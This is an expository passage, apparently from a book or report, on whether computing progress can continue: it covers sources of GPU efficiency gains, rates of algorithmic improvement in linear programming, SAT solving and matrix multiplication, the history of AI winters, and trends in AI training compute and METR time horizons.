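Graphics processors, or GPUs, were designed to calculate the colours of millions of pixels at once. They also suit neural networks, which consist mostly of enormous numbers of identical multiplications and additions. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), reported that the company's chips rose from 4 trillion operations a second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion ten years later, and he divided the thousandfold gain into four factors. In a June 2026 lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he described a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years.

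| Source of gain | Ten years | Twelve years |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | about 13× |
| Manufacturing | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Two chips counted as one | – | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× |

(The figure of 13 is what remains after dividing the total by the other factors.)

The largest factor comes from using shorter numbers. Multiplying by hand combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, and circuits do much the same with bits. A 32-bit multiplication therefore needs about 16 times the energy of an 8-bit one. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision, and Nvidia moved from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4.

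A GPU uses less energy per operation when each instruction does more operations. Fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). On the first of these chips, each instruction then did one multiplication and one addition, which used 1.5 picojoules. In 2017 Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two small matrices, which takes 128 operations and 110 picojoules. Including the 30 picojoules of overhead, the energy per operation fell from about 16 picojoules to 1.1.

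Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero, which are common in neural networks. The manufacturing factor covers the move from 28-nanometre chips to those called 5 and then 4 nanometres. Only sparsity contributed less among Dally's original factors.

The total compares 32-bit operations in 2012 with 8-bit operations in 2022. In 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 is about 17 times as fast as the 2012 chip but draws about three times as much power, so performance per watt rose a little under sixfold in ten years, doubling about every four years. This matches the prediction from the fixed-voltage derivation, although the H100 devotes much of its area to shorter number formats. Dally's list also omits power, so some of the gain it attributes to design came from using more electricity.

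The research group Epoch AI avoids most of this problem by comparing many AI chips at a constant precision. In its October 2024 analysis, speed in 16-bit arithmetic had grown by 43% a year, doubling every 1.9 years. Performance per dollar had grown by about 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years, and energy efficiency by about 40% a year, doubling every 2.1 years. These rates are close to Moore's law but far below the yearly doubling in Dally's chart.

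### Which gains can Nvidia repeat?

Complex instructions offer almost no further gains. Overhead on current GPUs is about 11%, so removing all of it would make them only about 1.1 times as efficient. Smaller number formats could bring some gains, since formats can in principle shrink from four bits to two or one. But in Dally's figures the move from eight bits to four contributed only a factor of two, and keeping four bits accurate took new tricks, such as giving each small group of numbers its own scale factor and cutting off extreme values. Dally also proposes storing logarithms, which turn multiplications into additions. In a 4-bit format, this reduces the worst rounding error from 13% to 9%.

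Sparsity might yield larger gains if chips could skip a larger share of the zeros. Putting more silicon in one package always increases its performance, but cost and electricity use rise in proportion, and the largest AI models already need thousands of chips at once. A factor of two in the fivefold gain between Dally's two totals came from counting two pieces of silicon as one GPU.

That leaves manufacturing, the only factor that has continued steadily, but its threefold gain in 12 years is a doubling only every 7.6 years. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, on Nvidia's blog, answers for the company that each new processor needs newly invented ingredients and that its researchers keep finding them. So far they have, but this is the kind of growth that Ge and colleagues modelled, and fewer unused ingredients remain than in 2012.

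### Is general-purpose computing splintering?

In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argued that the move to specialised chips undermines the process that made computers improve. For decades, almost everyone bought the same kind of processor. Their purchases funded better processors, which attracted more buyers. Once a large group of users switches to specialised chips, sales to the remaining users bring in less money for development, general-purpose chips improve more slowly, and more users have reason to switch.

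The shift to specialised chips starts when ordinary processors improve more slowly. Like the rivals to optical lithography, a specialised chip keeps its lead only until the established technology catches up. A chip that is twice as fast loses its lead in 1.8 years if general-purpose chips improve by 48% a year, the rate Thompson and Spanuth used for their best years, and in nine years if they improve by 8%. Specialised chips are expensive to design, and a longer lead lets a company recover that cost from fewer sales. Thompson and Spanuth estimated that a chip with a twofold speedup used to need sales of about a million to break even, but needs only about 81,000 when general-purpose chips improve by 8% a year.

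They expected four kinds of computation to benefit: those that run in parallel, repeat in a regular pattern, need little access to memory or tolerate low precision. AI has all of these features to some degree. Database software generally does not, and some groups of users are too small to pay for a chip of their own. The two researchers expected both to be left in what they called the slow lane.

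Spending has since moved in the direction they predicted. Nvidia's data-centre sales in its financial year to January 2025 were more than twice Intel's entire revenue for 2024, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design their own AI chips. The effect on ordinary processors is less clear. Apple's and AMD's have kept improving, and the LineShine supercomputer reached the top of the rankings without accelerators. The same factories also make both specialised and general-purpose chips, so when AI companies pay for TSMC's next process, makers of ordinary processors can use it too. Part of the old cycle of shared investment therefore survives.

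Today's GPUs are also less specialised than they would need to be for the argument to hold. Dally defends programmable chips because AI methods change faster than hardware. He estimates that designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years, an investment that requires a broad market to repay. The drift towards specialisation is therefore limited, because a chip built for one task is the most efficient choice only while people still want that task done.

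### The accelerator wall

Specialisation can also run out of gains within one task. Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University called this the accelerator wall in a 2019 paper of that name. They used data sheets for thousands of chips to model the gain from better transistors alone, and attributed the rest to design. For chips that mine Bitcoin, performance per unit of area had risen about 500-fold in a few years. Better transistors accounted for a factor of about 300, so design contributed less than a factor of two.

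On this view, specialisation gives one large jump when a task first moves to a chip designed for it. After that, progress depends on transistors again, so if transistors stop improving, accelerators soon do too.

Bitcoin is an extreme case because nobody can change its calculation to suit the hardware. AI researchers can change theirs, and have retrained their networks to work with 4-bit numbers. Most of Nvidia's gains outside manufacturing depended on such changes. Programmers can also get more from existing chips by tuning their software. This is a good reason to expect the wall to come later for AI than for Bitcoin, but AI still faces one, since no number format has fewer than one bit.

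A different kind of hardware would restart the cycle. At Dally's lecture in Singapore, a questioner asked whether something other than silicon could be the future, and Dally replied that the alternatives were not yet competitive.

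## Algorithms and software speed

Computers can also finish a job sooner if their programs need fewer steps. An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem, and a better one saves time on every computer that runs it, including old ones. Software could therefore keep computing improving after hardware progress slows, as long as people keep finding better algorithms.

### How much did 113 families of algorithms improve?

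In 2010 a panel of scientists advising the US president wrote that gains from algorithms had far exceeded gains from faster processors in many areas. The panel's evidence came from one kind of problem, linear programming. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson studied how typical that problem was. They collected 57 textbooks from 11 fields of computing, one per field for each decade since the 1960s where one existed, and listed the problems the books treated as important. They grouped all the exact methods for solving each problem into a family and traced the history of the resulting 113 families through more than 1,100 research papers.

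They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the rate at which the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. Sorting a list shows how much this rate matters. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, takes a number of steps roughly proportional to n². Merge sort, which sorts short lists and combines them into longer ones, takes about n log₂ n. For a million items:

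n² = 1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1 trillion steps

n log₂ n = 1,000,000 × 19.9 = about 20 million steps

On a computer that does a billion steps a second, sorting a million items takes about 17 minutes with bubble sort and a fiftieth of a second with merge sort. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years would take about 31 years to deliver the same 50,000-fold gain.

Sherry and Thompson converted each family's total gain into a yearly rate:

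yearly improvement = (steps of old algorithm / steps of new algorithm)^(1/years) − 1

They then compared it with the average growth of processor speed from 1978 to 2017. The answer depends heavily on the size of the problem:

| Items | Gain from n² to n log₂ n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median family's improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 100× | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 50,000× | 30% | 15% |
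| 1 billion | 33 million× | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only for problems of about a trillion items. Just under half of the families hardly improved at any size. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, because their earliest methods took exponential time and later ones did not.

The count leaves out approximate methods and programs that spread the same work over more processors, both of which are common. Ignoring constant multipliers could also overstate the gains from new algorithms, since a method whose step count grows more slowly may do far more work at each step. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing the actual step counts for the oldest and newest algorithms in 65% of the families, and found almost the same gains. They concede that the remaining families may be the ones where the multipliers grew.

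A yearly rate also makes algorithmic progress look smoother than it is. An algorithm family that went from n² to n log₂ n once in 40 years would average a 31% improvement a year for a million items, even if it didn't improve in the other 39 years. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its original algorithm. Hardware improved steadily over the same decades, while algorithms improved in rare, large steps, much as in Sood and colleagues' Step And Wait model.

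Some algorithm families have also reached a speed limit that no method can beat. One problem, useful in genetics, is to find the stretch of a list of n numbers with the largest sum. Ulf Grenander's first method, in 1977, took n³ steps. He soon cut this to n², and by 1982 other researchers had reached n log n and then n. Any method must read all n numbers, so the family reached its final rate in five years. Sorting by comparison also has a proven limit. A list of a million items has 1,000,000! possible orders, and each comparison can at best halve the number remaining, so a sorter needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, needs at most 19 million.

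Across the field, algorithms improved more slowly after the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families then known. Sherry and Thompson could not tell whether later researchers had run out of easy improvements, had reached proven limits or had moved on to approximate methods.

### Linear programming, from 1947 to 2022

Linear programming finds the best value of some quantity, such as the cost of running an airline's fleet, subject to constraints that only multiply each variable by a number and add the results. The constraints enclose a many-sided shape called a polyhedron, with one dimension for each variable, and if a best solution exists, at least one lies at a corner. In 1947 George Dantzig invented the simplex method, which starts at a corner and moves along edges to better corners until it can find no improvement.

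Bixby (2022), a founder of the companies behind CPLEX and Gurobi, two leading programs for solving linear programming problems, recounts the field's history in *Linear Programming*. An early test problem with nine constraints and 77 variables took 120 person-days to solve by hand. In 1951 a computer took 18 hours to solve one with 48 equations and 71 variables. By the early 1970s commercial programs could handle 32,000 constraints, and by the mid-1980s people in the field thought the software could not get much better.

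The best linear programming software still could not solve an airline model with only 4,420 constraints. Theorists had already shown that the simplex method can take exponential time on specially built problems. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method always finishes in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, but in practice it was much slower than simplex. Narendra Karmarkar's interior-point method of 1984 cuts through the inside of the polyhedron of feasible solutions instead of following its edges. It also runs in polynomial time, and it was fast in practice.

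On the airline model, CPLEX's simplex code ran for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer without finishing. John Gregory of Cray then solved the model in 20 minutes with an interior-point program and recommended giving up on simplex. Bixby's team instead reworked the simplex code, applying it to the problem's dual, in which constraints and variables swap roles, and choosing more carefully which edge to follow at each step. On one workstation, the original simplex code took 27,765 seconds, an interior-point code 1,400 and the reworked simplex code 273. As with optical lithography, the old method improved greatly after an expert had advised abandoning it. The simplex code became about 100 times faster, and competition helped drive that improvement.

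Bixby's team also measured progress by running old and new software on the same computer. The 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days to solve a production-planning model with 1.6 million variables on a 2 GHz Pentium 4. The 1997 version took an hour and a half, and the 2003 version took 59 seconds. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) made the same kind of comparison between the best solvers from around 2001 and 2020. Koch, Berthold and colleagues also tested mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver breaks such a program into many linear ones and searches through them.

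| Problem and period | Hardware | Algorithms | Combined | Doubling time of algorithm gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1988–2004 (Bixby) | 1,600× | 3,300× | 5.3 million× | 1.4 years |
| Linear, 2001–20 (Koch and colleagues) | 20× | 9× | 180× | 6.3 years |
| Mixed-integer, 2001–20 (Koch and colleagues) | 20× | 50× | 1,000× | 3.5 years |

A combined speedup of 5.3 million times cuts a two-month calculation to one second. But Bixby saw no significant algorithmic gains in linear programming between 2004 and about 2015, then a roughly threefold gain on large models up to 2022.

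Solver makers have an interest in reporting large speedups. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) makes this point about a related 21-year benchmark designed by Gurobi's chief executive, and adds that the steady growth it shows comes partly from averaging over many problems of different difficulty. One of Koch's co-authors also works for a solver company. In their study, the new solvers could use eight processor cores while most of the old code could use only one, so the figures for algorithms include some of the benefit of parallel hardware.

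The averages cover only problems that both generations of software could solve within a day. Of 240 mixed-integer problems in a standard collection, the old solvers failed on 149 even on a modern computer, while the new ones solved those in 104 seconds on average. Depending on the time limit and the penalty for failure, Koch and colleagues could have calculated a speedup anywhere from 37-fold to more than 8,000-fold. They reported a 50-fold speedup and listed the unsolved problems separately, which seems the honest way to do it.

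Hardware and algorithms contributed almost equally to the speedup between 1988 and 2004. Solvers for logic puzzles show a similar balance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes an experiment in which solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999 did about as well as solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, by the economist Robin Hanson, suggests that researchers may always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but need fast computers to try them out. If so, progress on algorithms that run their steps in order should have slowed when processors stopped getting much faster at such work. Bixby's flat decade began at almost exactly that time, which fits the explanation. But it is a single case, and solver makers may simply have turned to mixed-integer problems, where customers had more trouble.

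Progress on mixed-integer problems resembles the multiplied S-curves of Ge and colleagues. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes it to decades of small improvements in many components. Koch and colleagues noticed that each new idea helped fewer problems than the one before. New techniques still appear, however. In 2020 none of the leading solvers ran on graphics processors, which suit tables full of numbers better than the mostly empty ones in linear programming. Researchers have since used graphics processors effectively, with methods that need little more than repeated multiplication by a table.

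### The strongly polynomial algorithm of November 2026

Khachiyan's result left open for 47 years whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm, one whose number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. In his method and Karmarkar's, the number of operations can also grow with the number of digits in the data. OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm on 24 November 2026. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts the problem as one of the two big open problems in optimisation, and Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists the algorithm among several results that came out that day.

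There is no sign yet that the algorithm has made any solver faster, and there is little reason to expect it to do so soon. Solvers normally store each number in 64 bits, so they rarely handle the very long numbers that a strongly polynomial algorithm protects against. The ellipsoid method also had a better theoretical guarantee than simplex, but it was slower on almost every real problem.

The other big problem was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that the number of edges on the shortest route between any two corners of a polyhedron never exceeds some fixed power of the polyhedron's size. Kalai ran a public online collaboration on it in 2010 but did not settle it. In February *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) still called it "the central open problem in this area". OpenAI's disproof means that a simplex method that visits only exact corners cannot always finish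 in polynomial time.

The disproof hardly affects real solvers. Huiberts gives the dimension of the smallest counterexample as 10^(10^19). Real simplex codes also do not keep to exact corners, because they shift the constraints slightly to avoid getting stuck. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

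3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is satisfied. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. By the 2010s researchers had reduced this to roughly 1.31ⁿ, but each extra variable still multiplied the time by a constant. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth because, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

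Theorists then showed that many other algorithms must be close to the best possible if the hypothesis is true. The evidence for it was mostly that nobody had found a faster algorithm. Fortnow and Gasarch's post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from two years earlier that evaluates three similar beliefs. Many people had tried and failed to disprove them, which Gasarch called "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting".

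In late October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic then published its own, based on an algorithm that one of its internal models had found without human input. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, give the main part of OpenAI's running time, where c is an unspecified constant:

steps ≈ 2^(c × n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so each extra variable eventually multiplies the running time by a smaller and smaller factor. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With c set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is 0.97n, compared with 0.39n for the older algorithms. The new method would be faster only beyond about 10^160 variables, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

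The theoretical gain still removes a limit that had stood for 27 years. It also removes the support for many results that relied on the hypothesis, although those results may still be true. The gain does not extend to every hard problem. The best algorithm for the Traveling Salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n cities, still takes about 2ⁿ steps, because rewriting the problem as a 3-SAT formula adds too many variables.

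Practical solvers improved throughout the decades when the theory was stuck. Most use conflict-driven clause learning, which guesses values one at a time. When guesses conflict, the program works out which ones are responsible and adds a clause that forbids that combination. Formulas from chip design often have enough structure for this to work with millions of variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat this method.

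The refutation was part of a burst of results that no one could have predicted by extrapolating from earlier decades. On 6 October OpenAI had released solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. In *Open No More*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) judged that theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. They also noted that the AI had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given, and that none of the results brought the field closer to settling P versus NP, its most famous question.

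### Matrix multiplication in theory and in practice

The school method for multiplying two tables of numbers with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and by 1990 it was 2.376. From then until August 2026 it fell by only about 0.005, even though Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) reported a technique that experts considered a major advance. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind reached 2.37117 in August 2026 and OpenAI reached 2.25 in October.

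In November OpenAI proved that any method built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions. The exponent had made its largest drop in decades and reached a proven lower limit within two months. Methods that work directly on the bits of the numbers might still do better.

For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, going from n³ to n^2.25 would in theory cut the number of steps by a factor of 512. But nobody seems to have implemented the 1990 algorithm or its successors, because their constant multipliers are enormous, and the same is probably true of the 2026 algorithm.

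Programmers have gained far more from tuning the school method. Charles Leiserson and colleagues (2020), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, multiplied two tables of this size on an 18-core computer with a series of increasingly careful programs:

| Program | Seconds | Gain over previous program | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | – | 1× |
| Java | 2,373 | 10.8× | 11× |
| C | 543 | 4.4× | 47× |
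| C on all cores | 69.8 | 7.8× | 366× |
| Work split into blocks that fit in fast memory | 3.8 | 18.4× | 6,727× |
| Instructions that handle several numbers at once | 1.1 | 3.5× | 23,224× |
| The same instructions, tuned by hand | 0.41 | 2.7× | 62,806× |

The running time fell from seven hours to less than half a second. Every version does the same arithmetic, so by Sherry and Thompson's measure nothing improved. The gain came from removing waste, and as with the instruction overhead in Nvidia's AI chips, a programmer can remove each piece of waste only once. The final version ran at about 40% of the computer's theoretical peak speed, so removing the remaining waste could make it at most 2.5 times faster. Any further speedup would need faster hardware or a method that uses less arithmetic.

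Starting from plain Python also inflates the total speedup. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) calls Python "completely unsuited" to this problem when a program spells out every step. Most scientists would instead use NumPy, a library that passes the work to tuned code. In a quick test in *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, NumPy multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in about 40 milliseconds, while plain Python loops took more than two minutes.

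## Booms, slumps and growth in artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) benefits from both faster chips and better algorithms. People describe its history as a cycle more often than they do for any other part of computing. In the usual account, researchers promise too much, their methods disappoint, funders leave, and an "AI winter" follows until a new method attracts funding again. There has been no winter since about 2010, although the leading method has changed twice.

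### The two AI winters

The AI winters are conventionally dated to 1974–80 and 1987–93. Early AI programs mostly manipulated symbols using rules of logic and searched through possible steps for a route to a goal. This worked on small puzzles, but a program that chooses between ten options at each step faces ten billion possible sequences after ten steps. Theorists then found that many of the field's central problems were NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves every case of such a problem quickly.

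In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave Britain's Science Research Council a scathing review of AI research, and the government stopped supporting AI at most British universities. That year the US Congress also barred the military agency ARPA, which had paid for most American AI research, from funding work not directly related to military needs. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh points out that the council wanted Lighthill's report in order to justify cutting off one laboratory in Edinburgh, and that Congress was worried about the military's power over universities, not about AI.

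Haigh doubts that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. Between 1973 and mid-1978 the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery grew from 1,241 members to 3,500, or about 23% a year. Although membership measures interest rather than results, a field growing this fast is not in a slump. The funding cuts hurt a few elite laboratories most, and Haigh suspects that people who worked there shaped how the field remembers the decade.

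The second boom and bust centred on expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. The best known was XCON, which worked out how to configure the computers that customers ordered from the manufacturer DEC. XCON began with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied, and the US military agency, by then called DARPA, launched a large programme in 1983.

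The problem with expert systems was upkeep. DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems by 1989, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Even at $200,000 a person, they would have cost about $12 million a year, well below the savings DEC reported. But few companies had as much to gain as DEC, and AI specialists were scarce and expensive. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its money to high-performance computing. By 2010 English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, and Haigh says this slump lasted two decades rather than six years.

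Expert systems had a technical limit because people had to write the rules by hand. The most ambitious attempt to get past it was Cyc, which aimed to collect enough everyday knowledge to go on learning by itself from books and newspapers. Its founder, Doug Lenat, estimated this would take 2,000 person-years. The project now has 30 million rules and has not reached that point.

In both winters the pause was mostly in money and reputation, so they fit the cycle claim less well than they first seem to. A method stalled and a new one followed each time, but research continued. Speech recognition progressed well under DARPA in the 1980s, and researchers kept working on neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". Neural networks, the eventual successor, were therefore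 available before the second winter began. A leading 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences, and they took over almost 30 years later.

### Training compute before and after 2010

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated it for 121 milestone systems built between 1952 and 2022. It doubled every 17 to 29 months before about 2010, close to the pace of Moore's law, and every four to nine months after that. They found no sudden jump in compute between the two periods.

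A single trend in computing power fits the decades before 2010, including the AI winters. This is weak evidence that the winters did no harm, because the sample contains few systems from those decades and could easily miss a pause of several years. The change of slope after 2010 is much better documented. Researchers began increasing their budgets, where before they had used whatever computing power their budgets bought.

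Epoch AI puts growth for notable models at 4.4-fold a year since 2010, although its own regression table gives 4.7-fold. For the largest language models it estimates fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold, which is a doubling every 5.2 months. Some of its estimates for individual models are:

| Model | Date | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
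| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

From AlexNet to Grok 4, training compute rose about a billionfold in less than 13 years. Doubling every two years would have produced an 84-fold rise.

### How much of the growth came from spending

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, makes it possible to divide up the fivefold yearly growth. The cost of training the largest models rises 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. The two multiply to 5.2, close enough to the total. On a logarithmic scale, spending's share of the growth is

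ln 3.5 / ln 5 = 0.78

or a little over three quarters. If budgets had stayed constant, training compute would double about every 1.7 years, roughly the pace that prevailed before 2010.

Companies are now spending on a scale with few precedents in computing. At the start of 2026, Amazon planned capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion, most of it for data centres. Epoch AI estimates total AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

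Epoch AI expects the trends in compute and cost to continue through 2030. If a training run cost $500 million in 2025 and costs grew 3.5-fold a year, a run in 2030 would cost about $260 billion, a quarter of what the industry now spends on AI infrastructure in a year. Costs could conceivably grow at that rate until 2030, but not for another two or three years after that.

Two easier sources of growth in training compute may run out before funding does. The first is that the leading laboratories use only part of the world's AI chips, so they have been able to expand faster than the industry. Once they use most of the chips, their growth will depend on chip production, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as training compute. The second is longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that these provided about a third of the growth since 2018,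 that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that the largest models will reach that length around 2027.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Better training methods reach the same result with less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every 7.8 months, with a wide confidence interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. At the central rate, a fixed amount of computation achieves what took 2.9 times as much a year earlier. Combined with the fivefold annual growth in training compute, this means "effective compute" grows more than 14-fold a year.

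*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on this multiplication. It compares models retrained with and without various innovations at different scales, and finds that the gains depended strongly on scale. In small runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of innovations may have cut the computation needed by a factor of only 20, compared with the earlier estimate of 22,000 and the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years.

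Most of the difference comes from one innovation, the Transformer. Before 2017 the best language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, processes all the words in a passage at once, and its errors fall faster than an LSTM's as training compute grows. At the compute levels of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. If that share applied to the 22,000-fold estimate, the switch would account for a gain of about 1,300-fold. Most of the rest came from the discovery that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text.

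Progress in training algorithms was concentrated in a few steps, as in most of the algorithm families Sherry and Thompson studied. The gains from those steps grew with the amount of compute, so a slowdown in spending would probably slow measured algorithmic progress too.

### From deep networks to reasoning models

Deep neural networks, which have many layers of units, became the leading method for image recognition in 2012. In an annual contest called ImageNet, the best program's five guesses missed the correct label for 28% of pictures in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep network that researchers in Toronto trained on two graphics cards, missed about 15%, while the best program using older methods still missed 26%. Progress with the older methods had clearly slowed, though three contests are too few to show that they had reached a limit.

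The next method was large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text and can then take on many tasks. It replaced networks trained for one task at a time because one model could do the work of many. The older networks were still improving, but by 2017 the error rate in the ImageNet contest was about 2%, which left little room for further gains on that test.

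Pretraining has diminishing returns built in. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's prediction error falls as a power of its training compute:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by about 11%, so steady progress requires exponential growth in compute.

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, codenamed Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long championed scaling, told Reuters that the gains from pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was trained with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and cost 30 times as much to use as the standard model, GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew it from its service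 for software developers within five months.

OpenAI had already released the successor, o1, in September 2024. It was the first widely available reasoning model, a type of model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers use reinforcement learning to reward the chains that lead to correct answers, which works best where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved 83% of the problems, compared with 13% for GPT-4o.

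Reinforcement learning also used little computation at first. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations and turned it into the reasoning model R1 with a total of 4.0 × 10²⁴, or 18% more. A company in that position could quadruple its computation for reinforcement learning while raising its total by only 45%. It can do this only once, because when reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the computing budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

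Pretraining seems to have had falling returns before reasoning models arrived, but not to have reached its ceiling. The best check is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one open-ended scale. Its top score has risen by 14 points a year since o1, against six points a year for models without reasoning. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Google researcher Oriol Vinyals credited better pretraining as well as better later training and saw "no walls in sight". He had a product to promote, but it would be odd for a company to keep paying for ever larger pretraining runs that had stopped working.

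Reasoning models appeared two months before the reports of a slowdown, which fits the claim of a cycle. But they did not replace pretrained models, because developers build them on top of pretrained models. The gains from the two multiply, as in Ge and colleagues' model of components that mature one by one. The dates are no more regular than in the other cases. If deep networks took over in 2012, large-scale pretraining in 2020 with GPT-3, and reasoning in 2024, the gaps were eight years and four years.

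### METR's time horizons

The nonprofit METR tests how capable AI systems are, and in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) it introduced a measure in units of human time. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

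chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as t grows, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which that chance is one half. If β is 1, the system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

A system's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. Among tasks of one and a half to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

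In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the doubling times:

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the new tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of about five hours and 20 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with about 12 hours, although *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do most of the tasks. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

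METR did not fit an S-curve, because the data showed no slowing from which to estimate a ceiling. But an exponential forecast depends heavily on which years the trend covers. The three trends on the new tasks, extended from Opus 4.6 to early December 2026, give horizons of about 35, 60 and 130 hours.

### Objections to extending the line

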